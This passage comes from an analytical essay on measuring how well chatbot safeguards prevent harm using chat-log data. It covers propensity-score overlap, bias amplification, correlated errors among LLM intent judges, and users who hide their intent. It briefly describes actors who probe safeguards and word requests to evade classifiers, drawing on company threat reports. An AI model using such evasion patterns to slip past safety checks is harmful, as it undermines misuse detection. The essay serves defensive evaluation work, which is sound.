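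An average difference of 0.013 in features that half the accounts have is a standardised difference of about 0.03, well under the usual limit of 0.1. So with 10,000 independent features, strict overlap would require the groups in an LSPS study to be nearly balanced before any matching. D'Amour and colleagues point out that regularisation does not avoid these restrictions. The LASSO penalty can pull the fitted scores towards the middle, so that a study passes the equipoise check even though the true scores are extreme. In that case the model has also left out some of the information meant to stand in for intent.

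### Features with a common cause

Real features are not independent, and the limit is much looser when a few hidden factors drive most of them. The largest eigenvalue then grows in proportion to the number of features, which cancels the division by √p. For instance, ten thousand copies of one feature are no more restrictive than a single copy.

Intent could be such a factor. Someone who wants to write malware may ask about antivirus software, stolen passwords and hiding network traffic, so features that track these topics would tend to occur together.

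In one of the cases that D’Amour and colleagues discuss, treatment depends only on a hidden factor U, and the features are related to treatment only through it. The propensity score is then an average of the scores for the possible values of U:

e(x) = E[P(A = 1 | U) | x]

In the running example, where the safeguard reaches 60% of accounts with harmful intent and 10% of the others, this becomes

e(x) = 0.1 + 0.5 × P(harmful intent | x)

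This score stays between 0.1 and 0.6 whatever features the analyst uses. If the only feature is the flag for questions about avoiding detection, the score is 0.33 for flagged accounts and 0.11 for the rest. If the features determine intent exactly, the score is 0.6 for one kind of intent and 0.1 for the other. An analyst who knows every account's intent can therefore still find treated and untreated accounts of both kinds.

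This depends on the features having no other link to exposure, which is unlikely in a chat log. The log also records how often people write and what about, and both affect their chance of triggering a classifier. The groups can still overlap despite a few such factors, as long as no combination of them makes exposure nearly certain. When Fable's classifiers blocked almost all biology queries, someone who asked biology questions every day was almost certain to be blocked at some point, whatever their intent.

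### Which safeguards leave comparable users?

Features can pinpoint intent and still leave overlap if exposure is random among users with the same intent. Users' own choices may come close to this, for instance if people with the same aims differ in whether they noticed a setting. Rules about who may choose can remove overlap. If only organisations can apply for a model with fewer safeguards, a personal account always has the full set. Labrecque, Poole and Stang (2025), in *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited*, call this exposure compulsion. They argue that a valid target population contains only people who could have been either exposed or unexposed. A comparison of the two models could therefore measure the effect for eligible organisations but not for everyone else.

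If a classifier with a fixed threshold uses the logged text to decide whether to apply the safeguard, there is no overlap once the analyst adjusts for that text. Requests above the threshold have a propensity score of 1, and those below it have a score of 0. The exception for hidden factors does not help, because the treatment depends on the text itself.

Gui and Veitch (2022) studied a similar problem in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*. They wanted to estimate how a property of a text, such as whether an email is polite, affects an outcome, such as the time until a reply. The text determines whether the email is polite, so adjusting for all of it leaves no comparable polite and impolite emails. Their solution is to discard the part of the text that affects only the treatment (here, politeness). They train a language model to predict the outcome twice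 for each text, once as if it were treated and once as if it were not. They then estimate the propensity score from these two predictions instead of the text, and use the predictions and the propensity score in double machine learning.

For a safeguard, this would mean comparing blocked and unblocked requests that have the same predicted harm. It could work with a crude classifier, which might block a harmless biology question but not a harmless cooking question, even though both have a predicted harm close to zero. But the method requires some of the text to affect the classifier without affecting harm, and a good classifier responds to little except signs of harm. A more accurate classifier therefore leaves the analyst less text to discard, and the most dangerous requests may have no unblocked counterparts. Gui and Veitch also assume that the text contains all common causes of treatment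 and outcome, which is in doubt when intent is missing from the text. The analyst can at least check the scores based on the two predictions to see whether overlap still fails.

Using accounts as the unit of analysis and leaving out the message that triggered the safeguard can restore overlap. Two accounts with the same history up to Monday may then differ in whether they trigger the classifier on Tuesday, but the reason may be that one user now has a harmful plan. *Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification* describes earlier simulations in which propensity score methods could balance the measured features only because unmeasured causes of treatment still varied. Balancing the features made the groups differ more in those causes. This is harmless if the unmeasured cause is a random rollout, but if it is intent, the comparison is biased and lacks the information that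 would have corrected it.

When a company switches everyone to a safeguard at once, intent doesn't affect who gets it, but only earlier periods remain for comparison. Adding thousands of features can spoil this comparison too. The date determines treatment exactly, so the analyst has to leave it out and assume that harm would otherwise have stayed the same among similar users. But many words identify the period almost as well as the date does. If a film came out in the same week as the safeguard, its title would appear in later logs and hardly ever in earlier ones. An LSPS model that included every word could predict which period an account came from, and overlap would fail again.

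### Dropping accounts without counterparts

The usual remedy for poor overlap is trimming, which drops units with extreme scores. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions two common rules, which keep units with scores from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.05 to 0.95. Truncation instead keeps every unit and replaces any score beyond a limit with that limit. The textbook notes that trimming often stabilises weighted estimates but adds arbitrariness, because the analyst chooses the cut-off.

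The review *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) concludes that when overlap is poor, trimming often matters more than the choice of estimation method. In the Windows study, dropping devices with too little overlap more than halved the difference in performance before any other adjustment.

However, trimming changes the population the estimate describes. Suppose the safeguard in the running example reached 95% of accounts with harmful intent instead of 60%, and still reached 10% of the others. If the logs recorded intent, the 0.1 to 0.9 rule would drop all 5,000 accounts with harmful intent, because their score is 0.95, and keep the other 95,000. The estimated effect would be a fall of 0.1 percentage points, from 0.2% to 0.1%, while the average effect in the full population is a fall of about 0.6 points. The estimate would be correct for the remaining accounts, but without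 the safeguard, the dropped accounts would cause 84% of harmful events.

The risk ratio would still be 0.5, but only because the example assumes that the safeguard works equally well for everyone. Determined attackers may get around a block that stops careless users. A trimmed analysis could then give a risk ratio of 0.5 even though the safeguard reduces harm much less among the people it was built to stop.

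How many accounts an analyst must drop depends on how well the features predict exposure. Among accounts with scores between 0.1 and 0.9, even the best possible classifier guesses wrongly at least 10% of the time. If that classifier is wrong for only 1% of all accounts, then at most 10% of accounts can have scores in this range. D’Amour and colleagues prove this as a general rule:

share of accounts kept ≤ (1 − accuracy of the best classifier) / η

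An analyst who can predict exposure with 99% accuracy therefore has to discard at least 90% of the accounts.

Overlap weights are a smoother version of trimming. They weight each account by e(x)[1 − e(x)], so accounts count for less as their treatment becomes more predictable. In the example with 95% exposure, they would give a fall of 0.37 points. This lies between the trimmed result and the average effect, but it applies to a different weighting of the accounts from either. Keeping every account and using ordinary weights can make the estimate imprecise. In a simulation with one feature, *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) found that a doubly robust estimator had wide intervals around the true effect when overlap was poor, while its trimmed version moved further from the original target as the region without overlap grew.

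Estimating the effect on the treated requires only that no propensity score equals 1. Harmless accounts that would never encounter the safeguard don't violate this condition, because the analyst doesn't need to know how it would affect them. Accounts that always encounter it remain a problem because there are no comparable accounts without it.

### Instruments and amplified bias

Adjusting for instruments, which affect the outcome only through treatment, can reduce overlap without providing any information about intent. It can also amplify any remaining confounding.

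Suppose the company in the running example permanently applies the safeguard to a random half of its accounts, while exposure in the other half still depends on intent. The random assignment is an instrument. A plain comparison of all treated and untreated accounts gives a risk ratio of 1.2. An analyst who includes the assignment as a feature has to drop the first half for lack of overlap, because every account in it is treated. The remaining half gives a ratio of 3.8. The true ratio is 0.5, so dropping accounts to secure overlap makes the estimate much worse.

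The plain comparison is better because many treated accounts were exposed by chance rather than because of their users' intent. Dropping those accounts makes differences in exposure depend much more on intent.

Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, derived the size of this effect for a linear model. Let Z be the instrument and U the unmeasured confounder, and scale every variable to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

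A = c₃Z + c₁U + noise

Y = c₀A + c₂U + noise

The true effect is c₀. Without adjustment, the bias is c₁c₂. After adjusting for Z it is

c₁c₂ / (1 − c₃²)

Holding the instrument fixed removes a share c₃² of the variation in treatment. The variation due to the confounder stays the same, so it makes up a larger share of what is left, and the bias grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c₃²). If c₃ is 0.8, the bias becomes about 2.8 times as large.

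Chat logs probably contain several instruments or near-instruments, which affect treatment strongly and the outcome only weakly. A random rollout group is the clearest example. Region can be another if the company releases a safeguard country by country, though how people misuse the service may also differ between countries. The classifier version also affects exposure, as it did when Anthropic retrained Fable's biology classifier. Adjusting for the version removes this useful variation, but leaving it out means assuming that users in July and September were alike.

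Such features are hard to identify from the data because an instrument, like a confounder, comes before treatment and is associated with both treatment and outcome. Pearl notes that adjusting for a feature can increase bias even when the feature has some direct effect on the outcome. For example, if c₁ and c₂ are both 0.3 and c₃ is 0.8, adjusting for the feature reduces bias only if its own effect on the outcome is at least 0.2. Pearl concludes that analysts should choose features for their importance to the outcome, since the best predictors of treatment also amplify bias the most. LSPS instead chooses features that predict treatment, although Pearl's advice is hard to follow when harmful events are rare.

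Outside linear models, amplification does not always occur. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017) proved in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* that it does occur with yes/no treatments under certain monotonicity conditions. For example, it occurs if the instrument and the confounder both raise the chance of treatment, their effects on that chance add up, and the confounder raises the outcome in both the treated and untreated groups. They also drew a million random versions of a problem with a yes/no instrument, confounder, treatment and outcome, and adjusting for the instrument increased the bias in 68% of them. This shows that exceptions are common, but real problems are not random draws, so the percentage does not predict how often amplification would occur in chat logs.

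How much adjusting for an instrument changes the estimate also varies. In a study of education and number of children that Ding and colleagues reanalysed, the estimate changed only from 1.77 to 1.76. In a study of small classes and reading scores, it fell from 6.00 to 2.97, further from the instrumental variable estimate of 8.73, though all three estimates had large standard errors.

Labrecque and colleagues simulated a population in which some people could never be exposed. The true risk ratio was 1.30, and an unmeasured confounder raised the plain estimate to 1.45. Dropping everyone who could not be exposed raised the estimate further, to 1.67. In a second version, whatever prevented exposure also affected the outcome, and dropping these people lowered the estimate from 1.81 to 1.67. Whether dropping them helps therefore depends on why they could not be exposed.

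Researchers disagree about how much amplification matters in practice. In 2011 Myers and colleagues suggested that adjusting for a near-instrument usually reduces bias more than it amplifies it. Pearl's reply, *Invited Commentary* (2011), argues that amplification may build up faster than bias reduction when an analyst adjusts for many features, which is a particular concern for LSPS.

Zhang and colleagues answer that if the features pinpoint intent, no confounding is left to amplify. If the features determine intent only partly, adjusting for them can increase the bias overall. In Pearl's linear model, when an instrument's effect on treatment is 0.8, the other features would have to remove at least 64% of the original bias just to offset the amplification from including the instrument. The single flag in the running example removed only about half of the error in the risk difference.

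Ding and colleagues recommend running the analysis both with and without a doubtful feature. If the results are similar, amplification is not a concern. Pearl points out that if they differ and the feature is known to be an instrument, the change is a sign of confounding. In the rollout example, the company knows it assigned the groups at random, so a jump from 1.2 to 3.8 would be strong evidence that the remaining features had not captured intent.

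## How much information about intent do thousands of chat features hold?

A jump like that can show that the features missed intent, but not why. Even tens of thousands of features can miss it, because many of them can repeat the same clue. Medical codes come from many visits, tests and clinicians, so when one code is wrong, others are usually right. Most chat features, by contrast, come from the same few messages. If a novelist asks how burglars choose houses, the topic label records crime, the classifier score rises, the word "burglar" appears, and the embedding moves closer to those of real burglars' messages. All four features wrongly point to harmful intent because the question is about burglary.

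### Three clues, or one clue three times?

In the running example, adjusting for a single flag with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity left the risk ratio at 1.8 instead of 0.5. Suppose the log contains three such flags with independent errors, meaning that among accounts with the same intent, a mistake in one flag does not make a mistake in another more likely. The analyst can then group accounts by the number of flags they have. The table gives the rounded expected counts.

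| Flags | Accounts with safeguard | Harmful events | Risk | Accounts without safeguard | Harmful events | Risk | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,169 | 10.5 | 0.13% | 73,322 | 149.8 | 0.20% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1,574 | 30.1 | 1.91% | 11,767 | 61.5 | 0.52% | 3.65 |
| 2 | 1,220 | 115.3 | 9.45% | 1,377 | 154.8 | 11.24% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1,537 | 153.6 | 9.99% | 1,035 | 204.8 | 19.80% | 0.50 |

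Weighting the rows by their shares of the population gives a risk of 0.86% with the safeguard and 1.04% without it, a ratio of 0.83. The safeguard now appears to prevent 17% of harmful events, but it actually prevents 50%. The ratio for the effect on the treated is 0.66.

Most of the remaining error comes from accounts with exactly one flag. In this group, 18% of the accounts that encountered the safeguard have harmful intent, compared with 1.6% of those that did not, so the comparison is almost as misleading as an unadjusted one. More independent flags would leave fewer accounts with uncertain intent. With five flags, the overall ratio would be 0.61, and with ten it would be 0.51.

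Flags that always agree carry no more information than one flag, however many there are. With three such flags, every account would have either none or all three, so the strata would be the same as with one flag and the ratio would stay at about 1.8.

Real features probably lie in between. Suppose all the flags agree for 40% of accounts, because they all depend on one ambiguous message, and their errors are independent for the other 60%. The errors of any two flags then have a correlation of 0.4. Three such flags would give a ratio of 1.27, and ten would give 0.93. The ratio would never fall below about 0.90, however many flags the analyst added.

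### Would several language models make different mistakes?

A company could try to get more independent clues by asking several language models to judge each account's intent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this idea on a different task, asking nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether the first implies or contradicts the second. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

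Kohli converts this correlation into an effective number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Here k is the number of models and r is their average correlation. The nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

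The formula describes votes rather than confounding, but it fits the running example well. With a correlation of 0.4, an unlimited number of flags is equivalent to 2.5 independent ones. In the example, the ratio approaches 0.90 as correlated flags are added, which is between the ratios for two independent flags (1.15) and three (0.83).

Shared errors also make it hard to check one model's labels with another model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. They overstated it most for models from their own provider or family. A company that used one model to label intent and another to verify the labels could therefore overestimate the labels' accuracy.

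Using separate texts should help more. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, proved that two proxies inferred from the same text are not independent, even given the true confounder. In their simulation, the odds ratio between two different models' answers was about 8 when both read the same text and about 1.9 when they read separate texts (1 would mean no association). Some association is unavoidable in both cases because both proxies measure the same confounder.

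Chen and colleagues also used real hospital notes from patients whose diagnoses they knew. They gave a language model two kinds of note about each patient, such as a heart scan report and a nursing note, and asked whether the patient had a particular condition. After they accounted for the true diagnosis, the model's two answers were still associated, with odds ratios of 1.6 to 2.4. When they used a different model for each of the two notes, the odds ratios fell to between 1.1 and 1.3. Chen and colleagues suspect that the single model relied on its training and made similar predictions whatever the notes contained.

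Even notes written by different staff, such as a patient's nursing notes and scan reports, can share an error if the patient has another condition that affects both. Chen and colleagues found a patient whose lung cancer, which was not a recorded confounder, influenced the descriptions in two notes. Chat logs are more exposed to this problem because one person writes all the messages in an account, and that person's job or hobby can influence every conversation.

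### New accounts and changing intentions

Features can't help identify the intent of accounts that have no history. Suppose they identified the intent of every established account perfectly but gave no information about new ones. If a fifth of the accounts with harmful intent and a fifth of the others were new, the adjusted ratio in the running example would be 0.90. If half of the accounts with harmful intent were new and the share among the others were still a fifth, the ratio would be 1.4, and the safeguard would seem harmful again.

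The analyst could drop the new accounts, as medical researchers do with patients who have short records. The estimate would then be correct for established accounts. But in the second case, the new accounts would cause 45% of the harmful events if there were no safeguard, so the study would leave out much of what the company wants to know.

Old accounts pose a different problem because their features describe past use. A person may use a chatbot for homework all year and turn to it in a crisis in December. Suppose half of the users with harmful intent developed it after the period the features cover, and the features identify the other half without error. The adjusted ratio would be 1.8, no better than with the single noisy flag.

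*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, *JMIR Mental Health*, 2026) describes a minority of chatbot users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Features averaged over a year would barely reflect such a change. Features from a shorter window would describe the user's current state better, but if a classifier is reacting to the same change, they may predict exposure to the safeguard so well that overlap fails.

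### Intentions too rare to notice

In the running example, 5% of accounts have harmful intent. The most serious intentions are probably much rarer, and the standard checks can miss them even when the log contains a perfect indicator of them.

Suppose that only 100 of the 100,000 accounts have a certain intent and that nobody else can cause the harm. As before, the safeguard reaches 60% of them and 10% of the rest, and it halves the risk for those it reaches. The expected counts are 6 harmful events among 10,050 treated accounts and 8 among 89,950 untreated ones, so the unadjusted risk ratio is 6.7, when the true ratio is 0.5. Yet the standardised difference in this intent between the two groups is 0.098, which is within the usual limit of 0.1 even before any adjustment.

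Analysts may also discard rare features before they fit the model. Wyss, Yang and colleagues (2025) dropped every code and text feature that applied to fewer than 1% of patients in their study of doctors' notes, *Natural language processing for scalable feature engineering and ultra-high-dimensional confounding adjustment*. This is a sensible way to remove noise, but in chat logs it would also remove a perfect indicator of an intent that only one account in a thousand has.

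LASSO can still give zero weight to features that pass this step, even common ones. Feng (2020), in *Causal Inference in Possibly Nonlinear Factor Models*, simulated 250 proxies, each equal to the hidden confounder plus random noise. Together the proxies contain a great deal of information about the confounder, but a method that uses LASSO to choose control variables kept relatively few of them. The measurement error in those few caused a bias that does not vanish in large samples. In the running example, a model that kept three of ten independent flags would give a ratio of 0.83 instead of 0.51.

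The LSPS balance check provides some protection, because it includes features with zero weight. If the other seven flags were clearly out of balance after matching, the analyst would know something was wrong. This doesn't work for rare flags, because their standardised differences are small to begin with.

### How well can anyone read intent from text?

The features would be more useful if a model could recognise intent directly. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, trained safety classifiers to describe the user's intent before deciding whether a prompt is harmful. From an existing safety dataset, they took difficult prompts that an earlier classifier had given a 35% to 65% probability of harm. Annotators read each prompt alone, described the user's goal in one sentence, and rated how harmful the prompt was. The resulting dataset, AIMS, has 1,724 annotations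 of 1,275 prompts.

The best classifier was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct harm labels and descriptions of intent that matched the annotators'. Its average F1 score on five benchmarks was 0.836. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The same training without the reward for intent gave 0.818, so that reward improved the score only slightly. The general-purpose model GPT-5.4 scored 0.815. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user conversations, the best classifier scored 0.743.

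A classifier that scores well on a benchmark may still be too inaccurate to use for adjustment. On a test where half of the prompts are harmful, a classifier could reach an F1 of 0.836 by catching 83.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagging 16.4% of harmless ones. If a flag for harmful intent had those error rates in the running example, it would wrongly flag almost 16,000 accounts, and adjusting for it would leave the ratio at 2.6. Newer models may have lower error rates, and ordinary accounts are often easier to judge than benchmark prompts, but the safeguard still looked harmful after adjusting for the single flag, which had a false positive rate of only 5%.

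The labels are also uncertain. When two annotators judged the same AIMS prompt as safe or harmful, their agreement had a kappa of 0.55, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so this probably understates agreement on ordinary messages. A more important problem is that the annotators were guessing, because nobody asked the people who wrote the prompts what they wanted. Even a classifier with a perfect score would only have learned to read prompts as the annotators do.

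Some requests don't reveal the user's intent. Like the vaccine researcher and the would-be attacker, a security tester and a criminal could send the same words. So could a nurse and someone in distress who ask about a drug's safe dose. Ferrao and colleagues found that roughly 30% of a basic model's errors were not corrected by any of three more advanced training methods, and these included errors on such dual-use requests. A more capable model can make better use of context, but it can't distinguish two users who have given it identical text.

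Morrin and colleagues make the same point about mental health, arguing that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript because two people in very different states may use similar language. They add that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, while someone with bizarre and disorganised thoughts may pose no danger. This is a clinical argument, not a measurement, so it doesn't show how often people would misjudge someone's mental state from a transcript.

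If the logged features miss part of users' intent, the resulting bias could make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose a safeguard responds to expressions of distress, and some high-risk users never express any. These users would be in the untreated group and look like ordinary users in the log. The untreated group would then suffer more harm than its logged features predict, and the company would mistake the difference for an effect of the safeguard.

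### Have text features improved adjustment elsewhere?

The study by Wyss and colleagues is the closest medical parallel, because it added text to a method very similar to LSPS. They linked the insurance claims of Americans aged 65 and over to hospital records from the Boston area, and compared pairs of drug treatments in three groups of patients. They created thousands of yes/no features from the previous year's notes, such as whether a word or pair of words appeared, and fitted LASSO propensity models with and without these features.

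The text contained information that the claims codes missed. Models without text features balanced the codes well but left a large proportion of the text features with standardised differences above 0.1. In the earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers left out whole classes of codes, and the remaining codes still balanced them. But balancing codes evidently does not balance everything a doctor writes down, which makes it less likely that account data and usage counts could stand in for what users write to a chatbot.

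Adding words and word pairs balanced nearly all the features but changed the estimated effects only modestly. In two of the three comparisons, the estimates moved further in the direction that earlier evidence suggested, and in the third the text made no difference. For example, patients on high doses of acid-reducing drugs had 2.77 times the rate of stomach and bowel bleeding of those on low doses, although trials suggest that the dose doesn't matter. Adjusting for the word features lowered the hazard ratio to 1.38 (95% interval 0.95 to 1.97). Every set of features lowered it substantially, so the text explains only part of the fall.

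Another comparison still gave a doubtful result after adjustment. Earlier studies suggest that anti-inflammatory painkillers can damage the kidneys, but before adjustment, patients taking them had only 0.41 times the rate of kidney problems of patients taking opioids. After adjustment with the word features, the ratio was 0.81 (0.64 to 1.02), so the anti-inflammatory drugs still looked safer. Some of the change in the ratio may reflect a different mix of patients rather than better adjustment, because the weights, like overlap weights, favoured different patients in each model.

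Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, collected posts by 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about their own companion on the app Replika. The posts covered the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika forum. They compared these people with users of general chatbots, users of voice assistants, and people who had not posted about AI assistants. Their propensity model included how often people posted, the 500 most common words, psychological word categories, and measures of depression, loneliness and similar states in their posts.

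Matching reduced the largest standardised difference from 0.42 to 0.23, which met the study's limit of 0.25 but would not meet the LSPS limit of 0.1. Yuan and colleagues then compared changes over time between the groups, which removes any difference that stays constant. Signs of loneliness and suicidal thoughts increased more in Replika users' posts than in those of any other group.

It is unclear how much of this increase Replika caused. The comparison over time can't correct for a difference that appears just as people start using the app. In interviews for the same study, people often said they had first tried a companion when they were lonely or lacked other support, and one participant had lost a partner. A year of earlier posts would contain little information about a bereavement the previous week. The study is a good example of how to turn text into features, but without a randomised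 benchmark it provides no evidence that those features removed the bias.

### What long histories could add

The prospects are best for accounts with long histories. Someone who has used a chatbot for two years may have had hundreds of conversations on different subjects, and a model that misclassifies the intent behind one may classify the rest correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest that separate posts by the same person could serve as separate texts. If five conversations provided five independent flags of the quality assumed in the running example, the adjusted ratio would be 0.61, close enough to the truth for many decisions. *Causal Inference with Noisy and Missing Covariates via Matrix Factorization* (2018) found that many noisy proxies can reduce the bias from measurement error, provided the analyst first combines them to infer the hidden confounders.

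Language models could also create more relevant features. In the study by Wyss and colleagues, embeddings worked no better than simple words and word pairs, but the study used older tools that turn text into numbers or clusters without reference to a particular question. A current language model could read a whole conversation and assess whether the user has a professional reason for asking, or has rephrased a request after a refusal. In the Facebook study of link sharing, one closely related behaviour was more useful than thousands of general features, so a few specific questions like these might help more than adding another 10,000 words as features. The review *Adjusting for unmeasured confounding in nonrandomized longitudinal studies* describes a simulation in which adjusting through weakly related variables required hundreds, if not thousands, of them.

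Adding more of a user's past conversations corrects only the errors that vary between conversations. A security researcher may have a harmless reason to ask about malware every week, and a feature that flags such questions as suspicious would misclassify the researcher every time. Fifty conversations would make the analyst more confident in the same mistake, unless one of them revealed the user's job.

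## What if users hide their intent or the safeguard changes what is logged?

The security researcher isn't hiding anything, and a feature that misclassifies the researcher's questions does so whether or not a safeguard intervenes. These errors are nondifferential, and under the conditions described earlier, adjusting for a proxy with such errors gives an estimate between the crude figure and the truth. But an attacker who has just been blocked has a reason to write differently next time, and if they do, the proxy's error depends on the treatment.

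In Zhang and Lee's notation, with C for the proxy, nondifferential error means that

C ⟂ A | U and C ⟂ Y | A, U

As Zhang and colleagues state the condition, the proxy's error also can't vary with the measured confounders. If account age is a confounder, a proxy that works worse for new accounts than for old ones violates the condition.

If the error in measuring intent from logged features depends on the safeguard or the outcome, it is differential, and the adjusted estimate can fall outside the range between the unadjusted estimate and the true effect.

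### A flag that misses treated accounts

The single flag in the running example marks 80% of accounts with harmful intent and 5% of the others. Suppose it marks fewer of the accounts with harmful intent that encountered the safeguard but works as before for all other accounts. The true risk ratio is still 0.5, but the adjusted ratios change as follows.

| Share of treated accounts with harmful intent that the flag catches | Adjusted ratio, average effect | Adjusted ratio, effect on the treated |
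|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 12% | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| No adjustment | 3.8 | 3.8 |

In the 5% row, the flag is no more common among treated accounts with harmful intent than among ordinary accounts. Adjusting for it is worse than not adjusting, slightly for the average effect and substantially for the effect on the treated.

The turning point is at about 12%, where 6.7% of both treated and untreated accounts carry the flag. The usual balance check would then pass, and adjusting for the flag would not change the estimate. Below 12%, the treated group looks more innocent than the untreated group, and adjustment moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

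Much of the damage comes from having a weaker proxy. If the flag caught only 40% of harmful accounts in both groups, the ratio for the average effect would also be about 3.1. If it caught only 5% in both groups, it would carry no information about intent, and the ratio would return to 3.8. In this example, the flag can become misleading, rather than just useless, only if its error rates differ between the groups.

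One check described earlier, that adjustment should lower the treated group's average risk and raise the untreated group's, catches only the extreme case. In the 5% row, the treated risk stays at 2.48% and the untreated risk falls from 0.65% to 0.64%, which is a warning sign. In the 40% row, both risks move in the expected direction, even though the ratio is still six times too high.

LSPS uses only features from before the index time, but the safeguard can still affect them. Users may change their behavior early because they have read an announcement or met an earlier version of the same safeguard. They can also delete old conversations after meeting the safeguard, which changes the record of the period before treatment.

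### Who hides, and from what?

Recent threat reports from AI companies describe users who try to avoid attention. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the company, sophisticated and persistent actors continuously test its safeguards and try to evade its misuse detection.

Users can also pursue harmful aims through ordinary tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose operators disguised their Russian origins and promoted a supposed expert community based in Israel. The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts, which many honest users also request. It led to a website with copied academic work and an index that presented Russia favourably, so some of the evidence was outside the chat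 logs.

These reports don't show how common concealment is, because they cover only people the companies caught and miss anyone who hid successfully. Anthropic also notes that its cases aren't typical misuse.

Requests may become less informative about intent even if nobody tries to hide it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that the techniques requested from the model distinguished the highest-risk actors in cyber operations, while use of the API or a coding tool did not. But the team expects requests to become a weaker guide as attackers rely more on the software they build around a model. A flag based on requests would then catch fewer attackers each year. In a study that compares usage before and after a release, the treated period comes later, so most of the additional missed attackers would be in the treated group.

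The direction of the bias depends on when users start hiding their intent. If they become careful because they encountered the safeguard, treated accounts look more innocent than they are, which makes the safeguard seem less effective than it is. If they were careful all along, they may avoid both the flag and the safeguard. The untreated group then includes attackers who look like ordinary users, which makes the safeguard seem more effective than it otherwise would.

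This second kind of concealment can push the estimate past the truth. Suppose the flag never marks an ordinary account and catches every account with harmful intent that met the safeguard, but only half of those that didn't, because the same careful wording gets past both the flag and the classifier. The adjusted ratio would be 0.41, so the safeguard would seem to prevent 59% of harmful events when it actually prevents 50%. With the original flag's 5% false positive rate, the same mechanism could bring the estimate closer to the truth by accident. If the flag caught 95% of the harmful accounts that met the safeguard and 57.5% of those that didn't, which is still 80% overall, the ratio would be 1.3 instead of 1.8. An analyst who suspects concealment but doesn't know which kind can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

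### Freezing the features

A partial remedy is to use features logged before anyone knew about the safeguard. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), a paper on people who adapt to automated decisions, helps explain why this could work. It divides the features a system observes into those that cause the outcome and those that only correlate with it, and adds causes that the system can't observe. People who want a favourable decision have a reason to change the observed features, but not the unobserved causes. An attacker who replaces a suspicious word with an innocent one is just as dangerous as before, so the old wording is the better guide to intent.

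*Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a model of people who change their recorded characteristics after an institution announces a rule. The expected gain from a rule π is

G(π) = E[τ(X) π(X^π)]

Here X is a person's original characteristics, and X^π is what those characteristics become, or what the person reports them to be, once the rule is known. The treatment effect τ depends on X, but the rule assigns treatment using X^π. Similarly, a company could use frozen features to describe its users and current features to explain why the classifier acted.

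The model assumes that users changing their characteristics doesn't directly affect the outcome. This is plausible if a user only avoids a few words, but less plausible if they have to ask questions so vague that the answers become useless. In that case the concealment itself prevents harm, and this benefit is part of the safeguard's effect. The model also assumes that the original characteristics account for all confounding, so it can't show that frozen features are good enough.

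Freezing the features also has drawbacks. They become more outdated every month, so they miss intentions that develop later, and accounts opened after the announcement have no frozen features. Freezing also doesn't help with people who were already hiding their intent before the announcement.

A faulty measurement of intent does not bias the estimate in one special case, when the decision being studied was based on the measurement itself. *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who starts treatment based on a CD4 count, a measure of immune cells that contains some error. The doctor never sees the true count, so adjusting for the measured count is enough.

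The same would be true of a chatbot if a stored classifier score alone decided which requests the safeguard applied to. A disguised request would receive a low score, and the analyst would compare it to other requests with the same score. But this comparison isn't possible with a fixed threshold, because the safeguard then applies to either all requests with a given score or none of them. The exception doesn't extend easily to accounts, because intent also affects what people ask for.

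### Features that the safeguard helped to create

If users word their requests more mildly after a block, adjusting for that wording would hide part of the safeguard's effect. *Some Reflections on Drawing Causal Inference using Textual Data* (2022) uses the term post-treatment bias for such errors. To avoid them, an analyst should adjust only for variables that come before the safeguard acts or that it cannot affect.

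This rule is harder to follow with text because a single document can contain both kinds of information. Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022), in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, call this problem treatment leakage. They had GPT-2, an early language model, write documents in which some paragraphs depended on a hidden confounder and others on whether the unit had received the treatment. They set the true effect at 5 and estimated it in several ways.

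| What the analysis adjusted for, besides the measured variables | Estimated effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| The hidden confounder itself | 5.5 (3.4 to 7.6) |
| Nothing | −2.3 (−4.2 to −0.1) |
| The whole text | −7.0 (−9.4 to −4.6) |
| The text without the treatment paragraphs | 3.5 (1.2 to 5.8) |
| The text without the treatment paragraphs and the confounder paragraphs | −2.9 (−5.1 to −0.6) |

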